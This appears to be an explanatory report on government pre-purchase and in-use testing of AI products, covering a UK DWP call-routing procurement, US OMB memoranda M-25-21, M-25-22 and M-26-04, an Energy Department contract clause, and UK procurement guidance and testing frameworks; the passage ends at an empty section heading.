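# Government testing of AI systems before purchase: what buyers learn and what leverage they gain

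## What does it mean for a government to test AI before buying it?

Buyer-side testing means running tests on an AI product that a government may buy or has already bought. The government's own staff may run them, or an outside body may do so on its behalf. The government acts as a customer rather than a regulator, so its main sanction is to withhold payment. Interest in the practice has grown as governments have bought more AI. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Many governments have no law that requires AI developers to open their models to inspection, but they all buy software, and as customers they can ask to test a product before they sign a contract (pre-award) or while they use it (post-award).

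### One purchase, from need to renewal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers the UK's state pension and a range of benefits for about 20 million people. Its contract for software that routes incoming phone calls was due to end in 2025. Callers say in their own words why they are ringing, and the software sends them to an adviser or a self-service option. A caller whose disability payment has stopped might be sent to the pensions queue or never reach a person. A text-based benefits chatbot would go through the same stages, and the errors that matter would be similar.

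After establishing the need, the Department for Work and Pensions began market research. In its June notice, *Conversational Platform* (2025), it asked suppliers to fill in a request for information, held a webinar, and said it might invite some suppliers to demonstrate their products by 1 August. It also promised that nothing it learned at this stage would influence the scoring of later bids. A bad demonstration could therefore lead the department to rewrite its requirements, but not to mark a supplier down. The research did affect the budget. The department raised its estimate for the contract from £9 million before tax in June to £19.5 million by November, in *Conversational AI Platform* (2025), after new forecasts of use and a closer look at suppliers' pricing information.

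The solicitation, or formal invitation to bid, followed on 2 January 2026. The department's *Conversational AI Platform* (2026) set mandatory conditions for suppliers, including hosting in a dedicated cloud environment in the UK and at least £10 million of cyber insurance per claim. Suppliers that met them then competed on three case studies of their earlier work, which the department scored from 0 to 6 on criteria such as solution design (25% of the mark) and integration (15%). The top five could then answer written quality questions and submit prices.

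The department compares those final bids by dividing each bid's whole-life cost by its total quality score, and the lowest price per quality point wins. If, to use invented figures, supplier A asks £18 million and scores 90 points while supplier B asks £15 million and scores 70, A costs £200,000 a point and B about £214,000, so A wins despite its higher price. If a trial on recorded calls had taken ten points off A's score, its price per point would have risen to £225,000 and B would have won. A test can decide a purchase like this one only if its result counts towards the quality score, so the buyer has to write the test into the solicitation. The public notice mentions no trial of the product, but the full scoring rules are in a separate set of instructions to suppliers.

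The department planned to choose a winner by June 2026 and reserved the right to award no contract. The planned contract runs for four years from July 2026, with two possible twelve-month extensions. A buyer in this position could test something at every stage and could still refuse something at each one.

| Stage | A test the buyer could run | What it can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Measure the present service: how many calls reach the wrong team today? | The idea of using AI |
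| Market research | Try several products on the agency's own examples | A type of product, though under DWP's terms not a particular supplier |
| Solicitation | Rehearse the planned test on staff, to find unfair or ambiguous questions | Sellers that will not accept testing as a condition |
| Comparison of bids | Put the same unseen questions to every shortlisted product | A bid that falls below a published minimum |
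| Award | Repeat the test on the exact version the seller will deliver | To sign with anyone |
| Use | Check samples of live cases, and rerun old questions after each update | A new version, or payment, where the contract allows it |
| Renewal | Test the product again beside its current rivals | The extension |

A government can most easily reject an AI system just before it awards the contract, while it can still choose a rival bid. After the award, it can require only what the contract allows. Officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because it was quicker than awarding a new one, but that under its terms they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

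Some products skip the early stages. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies use, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor also offered a chatbot, which GSA had not asked for. When an agency has not stated a need for a chatbot, it has no bids to compare on how well the chatbot works and no obvious point at which to test it before awarding the contract.

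### Who knows what

When an agency buys a benefits chatbot, it buys an application, which consists of a model and its instructions, data, filters and interface. The underlying model is the general-purpose AI model that the application runs on, and another company often made it. The agency's contract may be with a reseller that built neither the application nor the model.

Companies further along this chain generally know less about the model. The developer has the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds), the record of its training, and the results of its own safety tests. The cloud host runs the model and can tell which version is answering and when the service fails. The integrator, which builds the application, wrote the instructions that steer the model and chose the documents it uses to answer questions. A reseller may know little beyond the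 price and the terms. The agency has what the companies mostly lack: real cases, staff who can say what the right answer was, and eventually complaints.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing and AI policy for US federal agencies, warns in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer. An agency that buys through a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through that party, both to get information and to get changes made. The same memorandum tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. So when a chatbot gives a wrong rule about housing benefit, the agency can see the error but may not be able to tell whether the model made the rule up or the integrator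 loaded an outdated leaflet. A reseller can often only pass the question along.

### Four activities that go by the name of testing

Officials and vendors use "testing" loosely, and the word covers at least four activities that yield quite different evidence.

The cheapest method is to read the vendor's documentation. OMB requires agencies that buy a large language model to request its acceptable use policy and its model, system or data cards, which commonly summarise the training process, known risks and benchmark scores. DWP also relies on documents. In UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a written answer of 2 November, a minister said that suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence", which the department assesses against its security requirements, and that assurance continues for the life of the contract. Documents can cover things a customer couldn't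 discover from outside, such as how the developer trained the model, but the seller decides what to measure and which results to include.

In a demonstration, the buyer sees the product working, but the seller's staff usually operate it on examples they know it handles well. The buyer learns what the product can do under favorable conditions and very little about how often it fails. A demonstration comes closer to a test when the agency brings its own questions and records every answer. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, mentions demonstrations and tests together and calls for conditions that closely resemble real use.

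In a buyer's own test, the agency or its contractor chooses the inputs, decides beforehand what counts as a good answer, and scores the outputs. Ideally it uses a held-out test set, meaning questions with known good answers that the vendor has not seen, because a vendor that has seen the questions can tune its product to them. Governments can run large tests. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the UK digital agency's assistant 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services in two public pilots, while staff measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust. The agency had built the assistant itself, so no purchase depended on the results, but the same method would work for a vendor's product.

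A buyer can also test how well people perform with the tool. *Helping the Helpers* evaluated a chatbot for caseworkers on US benefit programmes such as Medicaid, using a randomised controlled trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the most difficult client cases. That figure is arguably more useful to an agency deciding whether to buy than the chatbot's score on its own, since caseworkers may catch some of its errors and miss others.

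Finally, an agency can rely on a central public tester. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as skill at cyberattacks. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in 2026, the year an executive order directed the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, studies and tests the most advanced models for serious risks. NIST also runs other evaluations. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a programme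 that grades models on data exclusive to it.

A central tester can hire specialists that a single benefits office could not, and many agencies can use the same result. But it usually tests the model, not the application that combines the model with an agency's own instructions and documents. A model that does well in the laboratory may still send DWP's callers to the wrong queue. One agreement is meant to bring central testing closer to agencies' actual use. According to NIST, the centre supports evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, under this agreement.

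### What any customer can do

Most buyers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, training data or internal workings. A tester can ask the same question a hundred times and count the different answers, change only the claimant's name and see whether the advice changes, try to talk the product out of its rules, or compare this month's version with last month's. Testers cannot see why the product gave a particular answer, and they cannot establish that a fault is absent, only that the inputs they tried did not trigger it. In a purchase, the black box includes the integrator's instructions and filters as well as the model, because the tester's inputs pass through them before reaching the model.

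A few governments get more than this. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency took a key role in the voluntary testing programme. A state without such an arrangement cannot examine a model before its public release and is in no position to ask for a delay.

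A government can test AI as a customer, because a vendor that wants the contract has to let it query the product. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and buys digital services for the rest of that country's government, tests the AI it uses. Poorer states are large customers too, at least in aggregate. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13% of GDP on average, with AI a small share that is likely to grow. A state can test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without a seller's cooperation, though it needs the computers and staff to do so.

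### Leverage and insight

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* calls public purchasing the "first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector". Applied to testing, this view contains two claims. The first is that testing gives the buyer leverage, meaning the power to make a vendor disclose, fix or change something it otherwise would not. The second is that testing gives insight into the underlying models, including risks that extend well beyond the product on sale.

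A buyer can gain leverage without learning about the model. DWP requires hosting in a dedicated UK cloud, so any bidder without such hosting must arrange it, but the department learns nothing about a model from this. For a bidder that already had it, the condition changed nothing, so by the definition above there was no leverage. Contract terms can give a whole government similar leverage. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported in October that GSA had issued AI contracting rules for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking. A test that produces leverage may also leave the model unexplained. If a chatbot fails on housing benefit questions and the vendor fixes it by replacing an old leaflet, the buyer gets a better product but learns nothing more about the model.

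A government can also learn about an AI system without gaining leverage over its developer. In April 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Such an evaluation requires no purchase, and without a contract the developer has no obligation to the evaluator to fix any faults. A small state that does buy may have only slightly more leverage. Suppose its testers find that a chatbot gives worse advice in the country's second language and trace the fault to the underlying model. The developer has little commercial reason to retrain a model for one modest contract, and the reseller cannot retrain it. The state can reject the product, but if the rival products use the same model, they will probably have the same fault.

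## What do United States federal rules require?

US federal agencies buy and use AI under three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-22 covers buying AI, M-25-21 covers using it, and M-26-04 sets conditions of accuracy and political neutrality for large language models. All three bind agencies, and they affect vendors only when an agency writes their terms into a solicitation or contract. They appear to still be in force in December 2026, since the federal personnel office applied M-25-21 to hiring in August and the Pentagon issued templates for M-26-04 in October. The memoranda contain one binding instruction to test a product before choosing a vendor, which OMB qualified with "to the greatest extent practicable".

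### From M-24-18 to M-25-22

OMB's first memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), lasted about six months. It reserved the strictest testing terms for AI that affects people's rights or safety. An agency buying such a system had to evaluate it on agency data and, where practicable, keep that data from the vendor. The contract had to give the agency access and time to test the system in real conditions, or require the vendor to run such tests and share the results regularly. Agencies also had to seek a contract term requiring vendors to report serious malfunctions, normally within 72 hours.

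For general-purpose generative AI, such as a chatbot licence for a whole department, Young relied more on vendors' documentation. Vendors had to document their pre-release tests, their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and what they had done about the problems they found. She encouraged agencies to ask for evidence on specific dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, false content and security violations. Agencies could count documents from the AI Safety Institute, as NIST's testing centre was then called, towards the documentation requirement. This linked federal purchasing directly to central testing of the underlying models, and none of the current memoranda contains a similar link.

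OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 on 3 April 2025. By then, the older memorandum's general provisions had applied to new solicitations for eleven days. The new one applied only to solicitations issued from 30 September, so a purchase that began that summer seems to have fallen under neither. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the April memoranda would remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions. IAPP also found that much of their content resembled the Biden administration's. OMB dropped the provisions on red-teaming documents and incident reports, but it extended the terms on independent evaluation from AI that affects rights or safety to AI contracts in general.

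### Testing before the award

In one sentence of M-25-22, OMB requires agencies evaluating proposals to test the products on offer, as far as practicable, to learn what each can and cannot do before awarding a contract. Agencies should also consider building a test environment on their own networks for these trials.

This duty covers ordinary AI purchases as well as risky ones, but it is loose. OMB doesn't specify how many test questions to ask, what score counts as a pass, or who should score the answers. It doesn't define "practicable" or require an agency that decides a test is impracticable to write down why, so an agency short of staff can skip the test and leave no record that anyone could check. OMB also doesn't require agencies to consider the result when choosing a vendor, so an agency could find that a product gives bad advice in Spanish and still comply with the rule if it bought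 the product anyway.

Some earlier steps make a test easier to plan. Staff must identify the uses they can reasonably foresee and, as far as practicable, make a first judgement of whether any are likely to be high-impact. Where practicable, they must state that judgement in the solicitation. If the system has high-impact uses, they must also tell bidders what documents they will have to supply, so a vendor that cannot or will not supply them can drop out before the agency spends time on its product.

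### Contract terms for later tests

Most of the detail in M-25-22 concerns what happens after a contract is awarded. OMB requires contracts to let the agency evaluate a product's performance and risks regularly, such as quarterly or twice a year. In any independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to those data, which should be as close as possible to the data the product will handle in use. For example, a benefits agency might set aside a few hundred recent questions from claimants, remove the names, and have experienced caseworkers write the correct answers.

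OMB placed this data rule among the terms for continuing tests and did not include one in its sentence on comparing proposals. The phrase "any independent evaluations" is probably broad enough to cover a pre-award test. But an agency that let bidders practice on its test questions could argue that it had broken no rule, especially since OMB wrote only that the vendor "should" not see the data.

Vendors must give the agency the access and time it needs to run tests. The agency may instead let the vendor run them where that is most appropriate, but it must then watch closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or repeat the work, if practicable. For a chatbot, the results would need to include at least the questions, answers, marking rules and model version.

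The contract must also describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and it cannot stop the agency from disclosing internally how the vendor tests or what the tests found. Under M-24-18, contracts for AI affecting rights or safety could not stop agencies from disclosing their own tests and results, and M-24-18 did not limit this to internal disclosure. The newer wording seems to let a vendor negotiate a clause that keeps bad results from the public.

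OMB's choice of verb decides how much freedom an agency has.

| Subject in M-25-22 | Force of the wording |
|---|---|
| Testing products while comparing proposals | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
| Test environment on government networks | Should consider |
| Contract terms allowing regular evaluation | Must, where applicable |
| Agency-defined data in independent evaluations | Must |
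| Data closed to the vendor and close to real use | Should |
| Access and time for the agency's tests | Must (the vendor's duty) |
| Detailed results from vendor-run tests | Must; repeatable if practicable |
| Performance standards before a new version goes live | Encouraged |
| Return to the old version if the new one falls short | Encouraged |
| Notice of new AI features | Should consider, where relevant |

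OMB's wording is weakest on updates, which is unfortunate because a vendor can change the model under a product without changing the product's name. Suppose an agency tests a chatbot in March and the integrator moves it to a newer underlying model in June. The March result no longer describes the system in use. If the contract set a performance standard, the agency could refuse the new version or have the old one restored. Otherwise, it can only retest and complain. OMB lists vendor performance among the subjects that contracts must address where applicable, but then only encourages the actual requirements, so a contracting officer could fairly read a performance standard as either mandatory or optional.

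M-25-22 applies to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to extend them, which gives the agency a chance to add testing terms that the original contract lacked.

### High-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB's memo M-25-21, applies to the AI an agency uses, whether the agency bought it or built it. The memo sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. Agencies must presume that fifteen listed kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing.

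Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, maintain suitable human oversight, collect feedback from users and the public, and offer people a human review or an appeal where appropriate.

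Many agencies will have only black-box access, without the source code, model or data. M-25-21 allows for this, and these agencies must test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and getting back the results. Giving the vendor the data is hard to reconcile with M-25-22, under which the vendor should not see them, and with separate advice in M-25-21 to check whether vendors are training their systems on known test data. An agency that sends its questions to a vendor should probably write new ones for the next round.

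M-25-21 requires this test before deployment, which may be months after the contract award. A department can sign a contract in January, test the product in June, deploy it in July and comply fully, but by June it has no rival bids to fall back on. Agencies and vendors can struggle to tell at which stage of a purchase the risk and impact assessments belong, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*.

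Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that fell short. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that some agencies were not ready. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following it would raise the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Waiving a test of high-impact AI takes much more paperwork than skipping a pre-award test under M-25-22. Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though Vought did not put a number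 on either limit.

Agencies can avoid the minimum practices more easily by concluding that a use is not high-impact. Decisions about federal employment are on Vought's list. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI for writing job announcements or evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data and examines the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that AI summaries and recommendations could strongly influence who gets a job without agencies having to follow any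 of the minimum practices.

The text partly supports OPM, because Vought accepts that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. But he also wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 20 files. The official's review may well justify the choice among those 20, but the other 380 lost their chance because of the ranking, and OPM's reasoning does not cover them.

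A benefits chatbot raises a similar difficulty. Vought's list includes deciding claims and controlling people's ability to apply, but the AI must also be a principal basis for something the agency decides or does. A chatbot that only answers questions may not meet that condition, even if a wrong answer stops somebody from applying. M-25-21 would then not require the agency to test it, and the main remaining duty would be the loose one in M-25-22.

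### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025, and OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to carry it out. Under the order's principle of "truth-seeking", a large language model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under its principle of "ideological neutrality", the model must not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

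In every solicitation for a large language model, the agency must request at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox. This minimum does not include testing by the agency. A developer that already publishes a model card and a user guide has little left to write.

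If an agency decides that its planned use calls for more information, it can ask how the developer trained the model for factual accuracy, which standing instructions steer its answers, what its filters block, and whether the developer changed anything to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. It can also request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. OMB gives the prompt pair as an example of a method. A tester might ask a model for a speech in favour of a tax cut and then for one against it, and check whether it refuses, hedges or writes less for either side. OMB leaves vendors to run such tests, and it discourages demands for model weights. An agency could include prompt pairs in the product test that M-25-22 calls for, but OMB does not tell it to.

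The rules give agencies stronger means to punish a breach than to detect one. OMB says agencies should make the relevant requirements material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for their staff to report violations. Under the minimum tier, a biased answer is most likely to come to light through those reports, after the agency has bought the product. OMB also asks agencies to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

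The administration justifies the memorandum by arguing that the government should not pay for models whose makers have built in an ideology, and that officials need reliable outputs. The memorandum's terms give some support to the view that the burden on vendors is reasonable. Vendors can mostly comply using documents they already have, do not have to hand over their model weights, and may build in a political judgement as long as users can readily see it.

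The strongest objection is that neither principle comes with a measure. OMB does not define an ideological dogma or say how large a difference between paired answers would count as a breach. The executive order gives one example, "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), quoted in Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, but OMB left it out of its own statement of the principle. With one side's ideas as the only named example and payment at stake, a cautious vendor might tilt its model towards the views of whoever holds office, and a model card might not reveal it. People who share the order's aims also have reason to object, because a slanted model could pass the minimum on paperwork alone. Publishing a set of paired questions with a threshold would partly address both objections, though people would argue about the questions.

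The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 also relies on documents. Harper reports that it gives contracting staff templates for selecting transparency requirements, telling vendors what to submit and writing the contract terms. Each part of the department must comply with the White House directives but can adapt the language to the risk of a particular purchase. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA's own AI contract clause, 552.239-7001, was due to take effect on 19 October.

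### How the Energy Department applied the rules

The Department of Energy went beyond the minimum when it turned OMB's memorandum into instructions for its contracting officers. Its acquisition letter of 8 May 2026 draws on all three OMB memoranda and took effect immediately. The letter sets a deadline for the AI impact assessment, which must be done before the department issues a solicitation or, in simplified purchases, before the award. High-impact systems also need written agreement from the chief AI officer, legal review and cybersecurity approval before anyone signs a contract.

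The letter requires staff to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in solicitations and to demand a plan for testing and reducing bias. Every covered AI system must then go through validation tests for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before it goes into operation. OMB's neutrality memorandum requires no such testing, and the letter's requirement also covers systems that are not high-impact. But the department did not say who must run the tests, and they are not due until deployment, when the vendor may already have the contract.

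The standard contract clause attached to the letter requires the contractor to run and periodically update evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. The contractor sends summary results if the government asks. It is unclear who writes the questions, because the clause describes the test suites as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined. If the contractor writes them and the department only approves them, they are not a held-out test set.

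The clause gives the department considerable leverage after a bad result. The contractor must fix systematic bias at no extra cost, re-verify compliance every year, and give written notice before material changes that are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If it fails to fix a breach in time, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause also passes down to subcontractors at every tier. These could include the developer of the underlying model, though a developer that only sells the integrator access on its usual commercial terms might dispute that it is a subcontractor.

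The department also narrowed the rules in other ways. It applied the letter only to products in which AI is a predominant function, and it named Microsoft Office as an example of a product that may be exempt. OMB, by contrast, tells agencies to request information about language models inside other software too. For now, the department has also excluded the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

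### What the exclusions leave uncovered

National security systems are the largest exclusion. M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not apply to AI that forms part of one, and OMB only encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to them where practicable. The exclusion depends on the system, not the department. The OMB rules apply if the Pentagon buys a language model to answer staff questions about pay, but not if it puts the same model into a system for planning military operations, where a mistake could do far more harm.

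Other policies govern such systems, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, so they may still be tested even though OMB's rules exclude them. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a June 2026 presidential memorandum called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies and told the agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries.

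OMB exempts intelligence agencies from all of M-25-22 and from the minimum practices in M-25-21, though Vought encourages them to follow those practices. M-26-04 has no separate exception for them. On their face, the memos require an intelligence agency that buys a language model for ordinary office work to collect the four kinds of vendor documentation, but not to test the model.

The exclusion for common commercial products with AI inside them is the one most likely to grow. Under M-25-22, OMB asks agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A standard word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling is likely to be exempt, but it is likely to be covered if the agency uses it mainly for its AI. This distinction was easier to make when the AI in office software did little more than finish sentences.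 The same package may now include an assistant that can read a case file and draft the decision letter, and an agency that bought the package for its spreadsheets could plausibly claim the exemption.

M-25-21 covers part of this. It applies to uses of AI and does not separately exempt common commercial products from its scope. If a caseworker relies on the assistant's draft as a principal basis for refusing a claim, the agency should have tested the assistant first. To do that, the agency has to know that its caseworkers use the assistant this way.

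M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a chatbot that a consultancy chooses to use while writing a report for an agency. OMB tells agencies to consider whether their solicitations should require contractors to disclose such use. An agency that doesn't require disclosure may unknowingly receive a report based partly on the output of a model it had no chance to test.

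## What do the United Kingdom and other governments ask of sellers?

British central government has published a good deal of advice on buying AI, but none of the main documents requires a department to test a product before signing a contract. US agencies have at least a qualified instruction to do so in M-25-22. The Procurement Act 2023 governs how a British department runs a competition, and within its limits the department decides what to test. Sellers mostly have to describe things such as how their product works, where its data came from and how they deal with bias. The government's firmest advice on testing is for its own officials and applies when a system goes live, which may be long after the contract is awarded.

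### The guidelines and the Playbook

The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, wrote the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) with the World Economic Forum and several purchasing bodies. The guidelines suggested that buyers ask bidders to demonstrate good practice, including testing their model under a range of conditions and defining acceptable performance. The bidder does the testing, and the department scores the bidder's description of it. A supplier that writes well about testing could therefore score highly even if nobody in the department had tested the product.

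Under the guidelines, a department that wants stronger checks can run a proof of concept before a system goes live, hold a contest in which vendors tackle the same problem, or require an independent audit of the algorithms. Departments should also carry out an impact assessment, with "go/no go" points where applicable. The Office for AI left each department to decide what result would justify stopping, and pointed to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making for examples of risk questionnaires. After awarding the contract, the department should agree with the supplier on how to monitor the system's accuracy.

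British and American buyers get nearly opposite advice about sharing data with suppliers. The Office for AI suggested that buyers consider releasing data during the competition to help suppliers write better bids, provided every supplier received the same data at the same time. OMB wants buyers to keep vendors away from the data used in independent evaluations. A department can meet both aims by splitting its data. If DWP had 1,000 transcribed calls, each marked with the right destination, it could give the same 600 to every bidder and hold back 400 for the test.

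Some of the advice is dated. The Office for AI assumed that a supplier would develop an algorithm or retrain one on the department's records, so it told buyers to ask how the supplier selects variables and where the training data came from. A company that builds a benefits chatbot on somebody else's general-purpose model has no variables to list and probably can't say where the training data came from. The advice to avoid "black box" algorithms is even harder to follow, since nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer.

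In its AI Playbook, a general guide for officials, the UK Government (2025) extended its earlier guidance on generative AI to other kinds of AI. Officials "should fully test the product before deployment" and check the live tool regularly. The government recommends trying rare and extreme cases, red-teaming the system and setting measures of accuracy. It also suggests comparing accuracy across the groups that the Equality Act protects. It uses "should" for testing, but often uses "must" elsewhere in the Playbook, for example on lawfulness and security. The chapter on buying lists twelve things to do when drafting requirements, such as stating the problem and settling who owns new software, but trying out rival products isn't among them. For more on choosing a supplier, the government refers readers to its 2020 guidelines.

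One disclosure duty is binding. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. A department that buys such a tool can't complete the record without the supplier's help, so the government suggests writing the necessary disclosures into the contract. The duty gives the buyer a good reason to insist on information that the supplier might otherwise withhold, although the record is a description of the tool, not a test of it.

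The government also planned a self-assessment called AI Management Essentials, which would set simple baseline requirements for companies selling it AI. When it published the Playbook, it intended to build the tool into its purchasing frameworks after a consultation. The assessment would cover how a company manages AI in general, so a department would still have to find out whether a particular chatbot gives correct advice about housing benefit.

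### Questions that carry no marks

The UK Government usually issues procurement policy notes to tell departments how to buy. Its note on AI, *PPN 017* (2025), applies to central departments, their executive agencies and other arm's-length bodies, but it is an information note and does not require any testing. Much of it concerns suppliers who use chatbots to write their bids. It offers three sample questions for tender documents, and the third is whether the supplier will use AI in the product or service itself.

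Departments should not score the answers or consider them when assessing a bid. A supplier therefore loses nothing by disclosing that it uses AI, which presumably encourages candour, but the department also can't use the answers to favour a safer product. To favour one, it has to write additional questions of its own and state in the tender documents whether and how it will score them.

The third question is most useful when the buyer did not set out to buy AI. The government gives the example of a department that wants video conferencing for its offices and cares about call quality and the number of users. The supplier may include automatic transcription or live translation. Once the department knows this, it can forbid the supplier from training models on its meetings. It could also check how well the transcription handles regional accents, though the government does not suggest this. US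 agencies may treat such a product as a common commercial one and exempt it from M-25-22, so a British buyer that asks the optional question may know more about the AI in this kind of product than a US agency would.

### A testing framework for departments to adapt

The most detailed British guidance comes from government testers. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), reports that a community of these testers held a workshop in March 2025 and published a trial version of a framework that June. The Cross-Government Testing Community's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* covers systems that departments buy as well as those they build. It describes itself as a living tool and not "a checklist or a rigid standard". It also says that no AI system goes live under it without adequate testing,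 but each department decides what is adequate.

Under this method, a team first classifies the system's risk by its possible effects on people's rights and safety, the number of people it will reach and the novelty of the technology. A tool that corrects typing errors needs light checks, while one that diagnoses illness needs exhaustive tests, possibly including an outside audit before deployment. The team then sets targets, such as a maximum error rate and response time, and picks from nine test modules, which cover the data, basic function, bias, explanations, resistance to attack, speed, fit with other systems, trials with users, and monitoring in use.

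The testers use "evaluation" for checks on the model and "testing" for checks on the whole system around it, a distinction buyers could easily miss. For DWP's phone service, an evaluation would measure how often the model understands that a caller has lost a disability payment. A product could do well on that measure and still leave people waiting in the wrong queue, so a system test would check whether the call reaches the disability team and what happens to the caller if the software crashes.

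At the end, the team writes a report comparing the test results with its targets. In the Cross-Government Testing Community's example, a system meets its 90% accuracy target and answers in 800 milliseconds on average, within its one-second limit, but has two security weaknesses that need fixing. The team recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or reworking the system, and a governance board decides. The board may accept a safety or ethical problem that the team can't fix, but must do so explicitly. Before launch, the team should confirm that staff can override the system and shut it down. The team should also retest whenever the model changes.

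The weakness for a department buying a product is that the three recommendations are about deployment, and a bad report has no consequence for the supplier unless the contract provides one. If DWP's team recommended rework six months after the award and the contract set no performance standard, the supplier could ask for more money to do the work.

Much of the method also needs more access than most customers have. One suggested check compares a model's accuracy on its training data with its accuracy on fresh data. A drop from 99% to 85% would suggest that the model had memorised its examples. Buyers of commercial language models cannot run this check because they do not have the training data. They can still use the modules on function, bias, attack and speed, which need only inputs and outputs and probably matter most to a benefits office.

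The framework has some influence beyond the departments that wrote it. The NHS Business Services Authority (NHSBSA), which runs payments and other services for the National Health Service, is considering its own test framework based on the cross-government one, according to its *Testing AI*.

### Prototypes and purchasing lists

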